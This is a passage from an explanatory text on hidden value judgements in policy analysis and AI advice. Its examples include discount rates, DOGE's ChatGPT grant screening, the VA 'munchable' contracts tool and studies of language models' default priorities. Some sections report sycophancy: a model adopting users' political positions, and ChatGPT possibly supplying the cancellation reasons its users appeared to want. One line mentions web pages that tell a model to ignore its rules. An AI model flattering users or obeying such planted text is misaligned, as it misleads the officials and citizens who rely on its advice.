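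The baseline is the situation against which analysts measure gains and losses. Compared with today, the charge leaves each poor household $120 a year worse off. But suppose that without its revenue the city would have to raise bus fares, which would cost each of these households $150 a year. Compared with that future, the charge leaves them $30 a year better off. The choice of baseline depends partly on whether fares would rise, which is a question of fact, and partly on a value judgement about whether poor households are entitled to today's fares, so that any rise counts as a loss to them.

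The time horizon matters most when effects fade. New road space tends to attract new traffic. If the wider road saves seven minutes in its first year and one minute less each year after that until nothing is left, it saves an average of five minutes over five years, the same as the bus lanes. Over fourteen years, the average falls to two minutes. How far ahead the city should look is a value judgement, which engineers can't settle by studying how fast the traffic returns.

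### Discounting

Even with a long time horizon, most analysts give later benefits less weight. The discount rate sets how much less for each year of delay. At a rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ today. A flood barrier that prevents $100 million of damage in 50 years is worth about $61 million today at 1%, and about $14 million at 4%. If the barrier costs $40 million, the city should build it if the discount rate is below about 1.85% and reject it if the rate is higher.

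Economists often build the rate from a formula named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and it is the only forecast among the three quantities. The number η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer, and ρ measures how much less a person's welfare counts merely because it comes later.

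Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government set ρ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus, a critic of the review, used a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. The $100 million is worth about $50 million at Stern's rate and $7 million at Nordhaus's. Most of the gap between the two rates comes from the value judgements, since Nordhaus's ρ and η would still give 4.1% with Stern's growth forecast.

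Some economists would rather take the discount rate from financial markets. If the city can earn 4% a year, $14 million invested now becomes $100 million in 50 years, so the barrier should return at least as much. This argument is good if the city would invest the money and leave it to future residents, but much weaker if the city would spend it this year. An official who asks a chatbot whether the barrier is worth building without naming a rate leaves the model to choose one or skip the calculation.

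### How likely is likely enough

Many public decisions are yes or no, so a forecast that gives a probability doesn't settle them. A child-protection agency with an estimate of the probability that a child is in danger still has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts.

Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm of investigating a family needlessly compared with leaving it alone. Let c_FN be the cost of a missed case, the harm of leaving a family alone when investigating would have protected a child. If the agency investigates, its expected cost of error is (1 − p)c_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p·c_FN. It should investigate when

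p·c_FN > (1 − p)c_FP

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

If each of 100 families has a 0.25 probability of being a real case, investigating all of them means about 75 needless investigations, and investigating none means about 25 missed cases. If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should investigate none of the families. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation, the 25 misses count as 100 and the agency should investigate them all, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

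The same rule can be used in reverse to work out the ratio from the threshold. An agency that acts once the probability reaches 0.1 behaves as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a false alarm. Often nobody chose that ratio deliberately. If the agency has staff for only the riskiest 5% of cases, whoever set its budget has in effect decided how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

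### The argument from inductive risk

The same reasoning challenges the idea that experts can supply facts and leave values to politicians. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their job because they must accept or reject hypotheses. No hypothesis is ever completely proven, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

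The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis. They can report its probability, say 0.9, and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey added that one hypothesis can inform many decisions. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if children will receive it than if animals will, so no single standard for accepting that hypothesis could suit every user.

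Rudner anticipated part of this reply, arguing that to report a probability of 0.9, a scientist has to accept the claim that the probability is 0.9. This assumes that holding a degree of confidence is the same as accepting a further claim about it, which isn't obvious.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a stronger answer by looking at the steps before the final probability. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Researchers have to classify the borderline slides before they can calculate a cancer rate. Counting them as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while counting them as healthy makes regulators more likely to permit a dangerous one.

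Publishing both counts, as a defender of Jeffrey might suggest, works for one or two disputed steps, but a study with many disputed steps faces the limits of disclosure that Schroeder described. Jeffrey's advice is still worth following within its limits. A screening tool that reports a probability of 0.25 leaves the choice of threshold to an official, while one that reports "high risk" has already applied a threshold. The probability still depends on how people classified the cases used to build the tool.

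### The humanities grants

The staff who chose which American humanities grants to cancel in 2025 asked an AI system for a yes-or-no answer. In early April, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. Federal judge McMahon (2026) called this the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

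President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". The agency's own staff did the first review, rating grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. They rated a book about Black and indigenous farmers "high" because it discusses racial discrimination, the taking of indigenous land and environmental justice, according to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), filed in the case.

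Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over. Both were employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body created in 2025 to cut federal spending, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants".

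Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to begin with yes or no and give a factual explanation in under 120 characters.

Fox's question determined most of the answer. The words "at all" set the threshold for flagging a grant close to zero, as if a wrong flag did no harm. Fox left DEI undefined, so the model had to supply a meaning. The model received a short description of each project instead of the full application. Fox never asked about a project's scholarly merit, so merit could not count in its favour. The instruction to respond "factually" did not change any of these choices.

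Some of the results were wrong on any sensible definition of DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the digitising of Boston Pops concert recordings. It linked an edition of ancient Roman laws to DEI because the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". A clear definition might have prevented these mistakes.

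A better definition would not have settled the dispute over other grants. One grant paid for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Fox testified that the model had classified it correctly, because the film amplified the marginalised voices of women in Jewish culture. Someone could accept that description and see it as a reason to fund the film. Congress took roughly that view in a law that tells the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been under-represented.

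### What the depositions revealed

Lawyers for the scholars' organisations questioned the officials under oath. Fox admitted that he hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT and wasn't sure how it interpreted the term. Cavanaugh said that the two men had read the descriptions on the spreadsheet but none of the applications. He also confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep.

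Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, testified that he hadn't known about the use of ChatGPT and didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. When he was shown examples of its reasons, he agreed that some made no sense. He had asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

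The men made their own priorities explicit only in this questioning. The termination letters had mentioned only "the President's agenda" and fiscal priorities in general terms. In a deposition quoted in ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he regretted that people might have lost important income. He said no, because it was more important to cut the federal deficit from $2 trillion to close to zero. People can dispute that trade-off, for instance by pointing out that $100 million is 0.005% of $2 trillion.

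McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to cancel, and had supplied them. That is plausible, but the ruling cites no test of it. An auditor could test it by running the same descriptions with a neutral question and counting how many answers change.

### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government. She held that the terminations punished grantees for their viewpoints, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and came from officials with no legal power to make them. The government had suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, but McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name any case in which Fox had rejected the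 model's answer and spared a grant.

The free-speech ruling doesn't depend on the model's mistakes. In McMahon's view, the problem was the deliberate attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, whether or not the classifications made sense. The government would have had the same legal problem even if the model had identified DEI perfectly, so better accuracy would not have helped the documentary, though it would have spared the Dutch house.

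A serious counterargument is that voters had elected a president who promised to end this spending, and governments may decide what to subsidise. McMahon accepted that Congress can limit the purposes of a grant programme. But Congress had written priorities close to the opposite of DOGE's, and had put the agency's chair in charge of grants, with a council to advise on applications. An elected official's authority to choose the weights therefore depends on whether the law gives that choice to that official.

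The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, on 6 July 2026. It was pending in late August, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* listed the latest step as an order reserving 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees. The scholarly societies are pursuing a separate appeal over the closure of the agency's offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026).

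On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case about terminated grants to University of California researchers. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* explains that this left in place a Ninth Circuit decision that the terminations probably violated the First Amendment. A refusal to hear a case doesn't endorse the decision below, and the Second Circuit need not follow the Ninth. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) reports that a Fourth Circuit panel lifted an injunction against the same presidential orders. An appeals court could therefore still reject McMahon's treatment of ChatGPT as the government's instrument, though it is hard to see why a court would treat a chatbot as a separate decision-maker.

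### The "munchable" contracts

The instructions for DOGE's contract tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former soldiers, are public because Sahil Lavingia, the software engineer who wrote them, published them. He had no experience in health care or government and finished the first version on his second day, under a presidential order that gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them. It flagged more than 2,000, and the investigative newsroom ProPublica found that the department later cancelled at least two dozen of those.

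Many of the tool's failures were factual errors. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases held the right figures, and Lavingia said department staff later corrected the mistakes. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words, because Lavingia had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. A proper database and a model that accepts longer text would fix both problems.

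They would not fix the central test, which was whether a contract directly supported patient care. The model flagged internet service for the department's offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. That reasoning follows the instruction quite well, and nobody disputes what an internet contract is for. But the instruction treated support services as expendable, and doctors can't run a hospital without them. In another case, the model's answer described a service as essential for accurate medical records and billing, but still marked it for cancellation as a "soft service".

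The prompt also told the model to flag work that the department's own staff could do, and the model gave this reason for more than 500 contracts. Part of the problem was that moving work in-house only makes sense if there are people to do it. Lavingia acknowledged that the department had a hiring freeze, and officials were aiming to cut about 80,000 jobs. Someone could have added facts about staff availability to the prompt, but whether to take staff away from other work is a value judgement. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who reviewed the prompt, warned that moving work in-house could draw people away from patients.

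One contract combined both kinds of fault. It covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model marked every field "not found" and still called the contract munchable, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures". The missing text was a factual gap, but treating that gap as grounds for cancellation was a decision about who bears the burden of proof. A cautious designer would have sent such cases to a person.

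The prompt's revisions also leaned toward flagging more contracts. Lavingia thought that one set of clarifications probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that the tool wasn't "aggressive enough". ProPublica examined the prompt and found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. If designers correct missed cancellations but ignore needless ones, each correction lowers the threshold for recommending cancellation, even if nobody ever writes down how much weight each kind of error should get.

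The department defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that its experts and senior staff checked contracts several times before cancelling any. Lavingia said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and that he would never recommend following his code's output. Such checks can catch a wrong price or a missing page. But Lavingia delivered his list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and reviewers who start from that list are less likely to correct the test used to label them.

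### Allegheny's screening tool, choice by choice

Specialists spent years developing Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, so haste can't explain its value judgements. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) examines how the tool's developers selected data, chose predictors and turned the results into scores. The researchers came from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

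The tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years of a call to the hotline, which is a proxy for danger to the child. Caseworkers and a court decide on removals, so the outcome reflects their habits as well as the danger. If officials have been quicker to remove children from some kinds of family, an accurate prediction will reproduce that pattern.

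The predictors come from the county's own records, which cover people who use public services much more fully than people who pay for private ones. A parent who gets mental health treatment through a public programme may leave a record that a parent with private insurance doesn't. The developers were limited to the data they had, but they could have excluded some of it.

Several predictors record whether someone has ever been in contact with a system such as the county jail or juvenile probation. Gerchick and colleagues object to labelling families as risky because of facts they can never change. A statistician may answer that an old record still helps to predict removal. Both can be right, because the dispute is over whether a public agency should hold that record against a parent who has done everything possible since.

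The developers then converted probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 by ranking past cases and dividing them into 20 equal groups. The top score therefore went to the riskiest 5% of those cases, whatever their actual risk was. If the danger to every child fell by half and the county redrew the groups, 5% would still score 20. A call worker who sees a 20 can conclude that a family ranks near the top, but not that a child is probably in danger.

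A household's score is the highest score of any child in it, so larger families are more likely to get the strongest recommendation. Suppose each child has a 10% chance of a score high enough to trigger it. If those chances were independent, the chance for a family with four children would be 34%. Siblings share many predictors, so the real difference between large and small families is smaller. Averaging the children's scores would avoid this effect, but a household with one child in serious danger and three who are safe could then get a low score.

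Gerchick and colleagues found that design decisions of this kind could widen the gap between Black families and others in how often the tool recommended an investigation. The developers could have grouped the scores differently or dropped some predictors, with some or no loss of accuracy. It was for the county's elected officials and the affected families to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

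## How training gives a language model its default priorities

A language model's default priorities are the trade-offs it makes when nobody has told it which to make. The developers of Allegheny County's tool chose its outcome, predictors and scoring method one by one, so critics can dispute each choice separately, whereas nobody chooses how much a minute in traffic counts in a language model's advice. Suppose the council gives a model the scores for the three transport plans, leaves out the weights and asks which plan is best. If the model gives air quality a weight of 0.2 when it adds up the scores, and recommends the bus lanes, it has in effect valued a minute off the average trip at less than $49 a year for each poor household.

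### From raw text to an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text. Selecting that text involves a judgement about whose writing counts. Planners and motoring columnists probably publish far more about congestion charges than bus passengers on low incomes do, and a filter that removes abusive forum posts may also remove some drivers' honest complaints. The effect on later advice is hard to predict, because a model that has only been pre-trained has no settled position. It continues a motoring column or a planning report in the way its author might.

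A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", for example, it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). Developers correct this by training the model on questions paired with good answers. About 1,000 pairs can be enough for it to answer new questions too.

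Whoever writes the training pairs decides what a good answer looks like. If the examples always name a winner when a user asks for the best option, the model will tend to name one for the council as well. If the examples explain which priorities favour which option, the model will be more likely to give conditional recommendations.

### Rewarding the preferred answer

Next, the model writes several answers to the same question, and people rank them from best to worst. The company's instructions to these raters contain many judgement calls, and the raters add their own. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

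P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A recommends the bus lanes because they help poor households, B recommends the charge because it saves time, and 73% of raters prefer A. The formula then puts A's score about one point above B's.

The developer now adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. If the adjustment worked perfectly, each answer's new probability would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model used to give A and B equally often, and A scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, the model gives A 88% of the time. With β at 0.25, it gives A 98% of the time, so it recommends the charge in only 2% of its answers, although more than a quarter of the raters preferred it.

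This training step is therefore a rule for aggregating the raters' opinions. It gives each answer a single score for everybody, and so treats disagreement between raters as noise. That is harmless for a question about the capital of France, but raters may disagree about the transport plans because they have different goals. An engineer who sets β to keep the model's writing fluent also affects how much of the minority view remains in its answers.

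A rater's preference on one question can also shift the model's answers to other questions. The reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it relies on features they share with the rated ones. If raters liked the bus-lane answer because it mentioned poor households, the reward model may favour any answer that mentions them, including one about flood barriers or library hours. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants its Claude models to have, warns that training even narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might generalise from the rule and come to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

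Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their rankings learn to agree with users. This tendency, called sycophancy, could explain the opposite verdicts in AlgorithmWatch's test with two German political offices.

Developers now use language models as raters too. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate example conversations and rankings of answers for training, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). One model applying one text is probably more consistent than a large group of people, but any slant in its reading of the text affects every comparison it makes.

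### What the developers write down

Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, and generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a counterpart called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is mainly for people, who can use it to debate how the models ought to behave. Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority, which determines whether a developer or user can override it. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and concluded that the contrast between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character had, if anything, widened.

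Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it wants Claude to be seen as "fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum" on political topics. It trains Claude by rewarding answers that fit a list of traits. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, a report in The Verge, says one trait is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

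OpenAI's guidelines make objectivity the default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the current version of the guidelines, in which a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling. The model should give both sides' arguments unless the user explicitly requests a partisan view.

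The Model Spec also covers priorities that a user has mentioned before. If a user who has said they want predictable hours is comparing job offers, the model may assume they still want them, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. If the model treated the council the same way, it would give something close to a conditional recommendation. The Model Spec warns that a model which privately decides what people really want "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

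Anthropic's trait concerns how an answer looks to people with different politics, while OpenAI's rule concerns who may ask for a slant. A model could satisfy both and still have a hidden weighting of values. Preferring nine minutes saved to $120 for each poor household isn't clearly liberal or conservative, and a model can present both sides' arguments fairly and then add its own verdict.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that the idea of objectivity isn't coherent enough to use. He proposes that the same percentage of people on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. Suppose 80% of the charge's supporters and 40% of its opponents call one answer fair, while 55% of each group call another fair. Stray's rule selects the second answer, even though more people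 overall call the first one fair if the groups are equal in size.

An auditor can measure this, unlike "objectivity". But someone still has to define the sides, and grouping residents by income could give a different result from grouping them by whether they drive. An answer can also seem fair to everyone without telling the council which plan to build.

### Instructions and sources the user may not see

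Officials usually use a language model through a product, and the product's developer can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the official's question. The developer could instruct the model to favour cheap solutions, and the official would see only the answer. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an earlier edition of the Model Spec that users may not know such instructions exist.

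OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. A council that buys an AI transport adviser built on OpenAI's models would therefore need to see the supplier's system message.

Many products also search for documents and add passages from them to the question. If the search finds a motoring association's report on the charge but misses one by a tenants' group, the model can summarise what it was given accurately and still leave out the people who would lose $120 a year. Under the Model Spec, instructions in search results have no authority over the model. This protects against web pages containing instructions to ignore the model's rules, but it doesn't correct a one-sided selection of evidence. The names on the documents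 can also affect the answer, as they did in AlgorithmWatch's nuclear-power test.

### Where the leaning arises and how far it moves

In 2024 David Rozado gave political tests to 24 chat models and found most of them left of centre on both economic and social questions. Models that had only been through pre-training showed little consistent leaning, which suggests that later training stages produced the chat models' leaning. This evidence is weakened by the fact that these pre-trained models often answer test questions incoherently, and random answers average out near the centre.

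*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) still treats the effects of training text and later training as hard to separate. A developer could train the same starting model twice with different raters and compare the results. But outsiders usually see only the finished product, and as Timoneda notes, developers disclose too little for them to tell which step produced a given behaviour.

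Researchers know much more about how far instructions can shift a model's answers after training. Bernardelle and colleagues asked seven openly available models to imitate invented people, using 200,000 short descriptions, and to respond to 62 political statements. The descriptions shifted the answers even without political labels. The smallest models covered between 14% and 35% of the test's range of positions, and the largest up to 49%. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, but a left-wing libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economics.

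Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven leading commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude and Grok. They wrote system prompts for 12 political characters, from moderate to extreme, and added a condition with no character. Each model answered 70 questions ten times in every condition, for a total of 63,700 answers. The system prompt accounted for about 88% of the variation in answers to economic questions and 93% for social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either.

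The choice of model can matter much more than these percentages suggest. Bućan and colleagues chose characters that span the political range, which partly guarantees that the prompt accounts for a large share of the variation. They point to a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the character fixed and varied the wording of the test, where the choice of model accounted for more than 90% of the variation. An official who types a question without describing any political outlook is closer to the situation in that study, so the model's defaults matter a great deal.

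A large shift doesn't guarantee that a model reaches the position the user wanted. Suppose economic views are scored from 0 on the right to 100 on the left, and a model's default is 65. A right-wing prompt moves it 45 points to 20, while a left-wing prompt moves it only 30 points to 95. The right-wing prompt causes the larger shift but leaves the model 20 points from the right-wing extreme, whereas the left-wing prompt leaves it 5 points from the left-wing extreme. Bućan and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed about which way models are easier to steer because some measured the distance moved and others measured the distance remaining.

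The experiments suggest that a clear instruction can override much of a model's default leaning, so it makes sense for the council to put its own weights in the question. The experiments don't show that the model would then apply a weight of 0.36 correctly, because they tested whether models agree with political statements, which is a different task from ranking transport plans.

### Why the developer may not know

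OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the text, can teach unwanted behaviour by accident, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged when it published the October version that its current models did not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

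Timoneda's experiment shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from its developer's stated aims. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked six AI systems about subjects such as abortion. OpenAI's system adopted each user's position on abortion, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule that only an explicit request can override objectivity. Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and for almost nobody else, although Anthropic aims for even-handedness. All six systems readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so any restraint they showed on abortion reflected a policy rather than an inability to take sides.

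More capable models won't necessarily close the gap. OpenAI writes that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. Testing helps, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. But such tests can only compare a model's behaviour with what its developer wrote down. Neither company has published a rate at which its model should trade commuters' time against poor households' money, so a model could pass every such test whether its advice implied a value of $24 or $67 for the minute.

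## What current models choose when they allocate or judge

Researchers can learn about a model's default priorities without the developer's help by asking it to divide a budget, assign work or score policies. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. They found that models have default priorities, that some models repeat them almost exactly from run to run, and that models from different companies often share them. The priorities also shift with the form of the task, the length of the answer and the apparent politics of the person asking.

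To call a choice biased, a researcher must compare it with a baseline, such as current government spending or the midpoint between two parties. Every baseline contains a value judgement, and changing the baseline can change which model looks biased.

### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* reports how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divided a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model produced six budgets for Spain and six for Germany, for a total of 48.

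On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the money in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. European governments spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. The models gave housing about 8.7%, more than four times its real share, and employment about 11%, twice its real share.

The models also differed from one another. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% of the budget to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion in the $390 billion budget set by the prompt. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because all six of Claude's Spanish budgets put pensions between 24% and 26%. DeepSeek's allocation to health varied much more, from 7% to 24% of the Spanish budget, so a ministry that asked it only once would have learned little about its priorities. The developer's country didn't predict which models would be similar. The two most similar were Claude,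 which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

The researchers treat a large departure from present spending as a sign of bias, but present spending also results from political choices. Pensions take up so much of it partly because governments spent decades making promises to people who paid contributions. Those promises make a 15% share for pensions unworkable in next year's budget. As a view of how a country ought to divide its money between generations, however, the models' budgets could seem an improvement to someone who thinks the young get too little. The prompt gave the total and the country's main problems but not the current shares, so it could be read as asking for either a workable budget for next year or a view of how the money ought to be divided.

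Part of the gap arises because the models had to fund education, justice and the environment, which have no separate line in the European figures. Only about 59% of the models' money went to the five areas that appear on both lists. Within those five, pensions get about 25% of the models' money and 49% of actual spending, so the models give pensions about half their actual share rather than just over a third. Health gets just under 32% of both, so the smaller shortfall that the researchers report for it disappears.

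The researchers suggest that the models mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. A simpler explanation for some of the result is the wording of the prompt. It listed a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28% among Spain's problems, and housing shortages in large cities among Germany's, so the models may just have put extra money towards the problems listed. However, both lists also included an ageing population, and the models still gave pensions a low share, so the prompt can't explain everything. Running the task again without the lists would help to separate the two explanations.

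### Handing out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in a longer game. Each model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks, one at a time, to twelve workers, which are smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks are maths problems and factual questions. A worker earns a commission for every task, whether or not its answer is right, so the study measures each worker's welfare by the number of tasks it receives. The mayor can send most of the work to the best workers or spread it more evenly.

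Shi and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which compares every worker's number of tasks with every other worker's:

Gini = Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ| / (2n²x̄)

Here, xⱼ is the number of tasks that worker j received, n is the number of workers and x̄ is the average number of tasks. If everyone receives the same number, the Gini coefficient is 0. Suppose a town has two workers, and one receives 30 tasks while the other receives 10. The difference of 20 is counted twice, so the numerator is 40. The denominator is 2 × 2² × 20 = 160, and the coefficient is 40/160 = 0.25.

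The measure of efficiency is return on investment, or ROI, which is the number of right answers divided by their total cost. The cost of an answer is its length divided by the speed at which that worker produces text, so ROI is roughly the number of right answers per unit of computing time. The final score is

score = (1 − Gini) × ROI

This formula sets how much equality is worth. In the two-worker town, sharing the tasks equally raises the fairness term from 0.75 to 1, so it improves the score as long as ROI falls by less than a quarter. Some people might accept a fall of half, or no fall at all. Measuring fairness by the number of tasks is also a value judgement, since a person who thinks better workers deserve more tasks wouldn't consider an equal split fair.

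| Who assigns the work | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Efficiency (ROI) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest ROI so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

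(The scores don't exactly equal the product of the other two columns, probably because they are averages over the 63 task sequences in the test.)

Only five of the 20 models beat random assignment, and two simple rules beat all 20. DeepSeek-V3 comes first on the combined score, but Kimi-K2 would come first on fairness alone and Hunyuan-TurboS on efficiency alone. DeepSeek's first place is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives Claude Sonnet 4 a higher default score (30.22, against 30.04 for DeepSeek), although the main ranking puts Claude fifth with 27.98.

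Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that the models put total output ahead of equality. Their results only partly support this. The rule that favours the best performers reached an efficiency of 122, while no model exceeded 72 with the standard prompt, so the models gave up a lot of equality for little output in return.

Some of this comes from poor judgement about the workers rather than from values. GPT-5-High did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both fairness and efficiency, so no weighting of the two could put it ahead. Its assignments followed the workers' initial test results more closely (a correlation of 0.80, against 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3), and relying too heavily on those results wastes work whatever the mayor's goals are.

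The game also doesn't show what models do when nobody has mentioned a goal, because the prompt told them to assign work "fairly and efficiently" and they received the Gini coefficient and ROI after each assignment. The models chose how much weight to give each goal, and that weighting was easy to change. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When they threatened ten of the models with penalties for inequality, average fairness rose by 0.08 and average efficiency fell by about 6 points.

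### Dividing goods fairly

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, measured models' answers against people's. They took ten division problems from a 2007 study with human participants and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in each, repeating every problem 100 times per model.

"Fairest" can mean several things. In an example from Hosseini and Khanna, one person values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35 points, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets C, the second gets A, and B is thrown away, both have an equal 35 points, but the first would rather have A. If the first person gets A, the second gets B, and C is thrown away, they have 45 and 40 points and neither envies the other. Giving C to the first person instead of throwing it away produces the highest total, 120 points,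 but splits it 80 to 40.

People gave equality more weight than the models did. In one problem, 32.6% of human participants proposed the perfectly equal division, making it their most common choice. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models tended to propose divisions that were free of envy or that wasted nothing.

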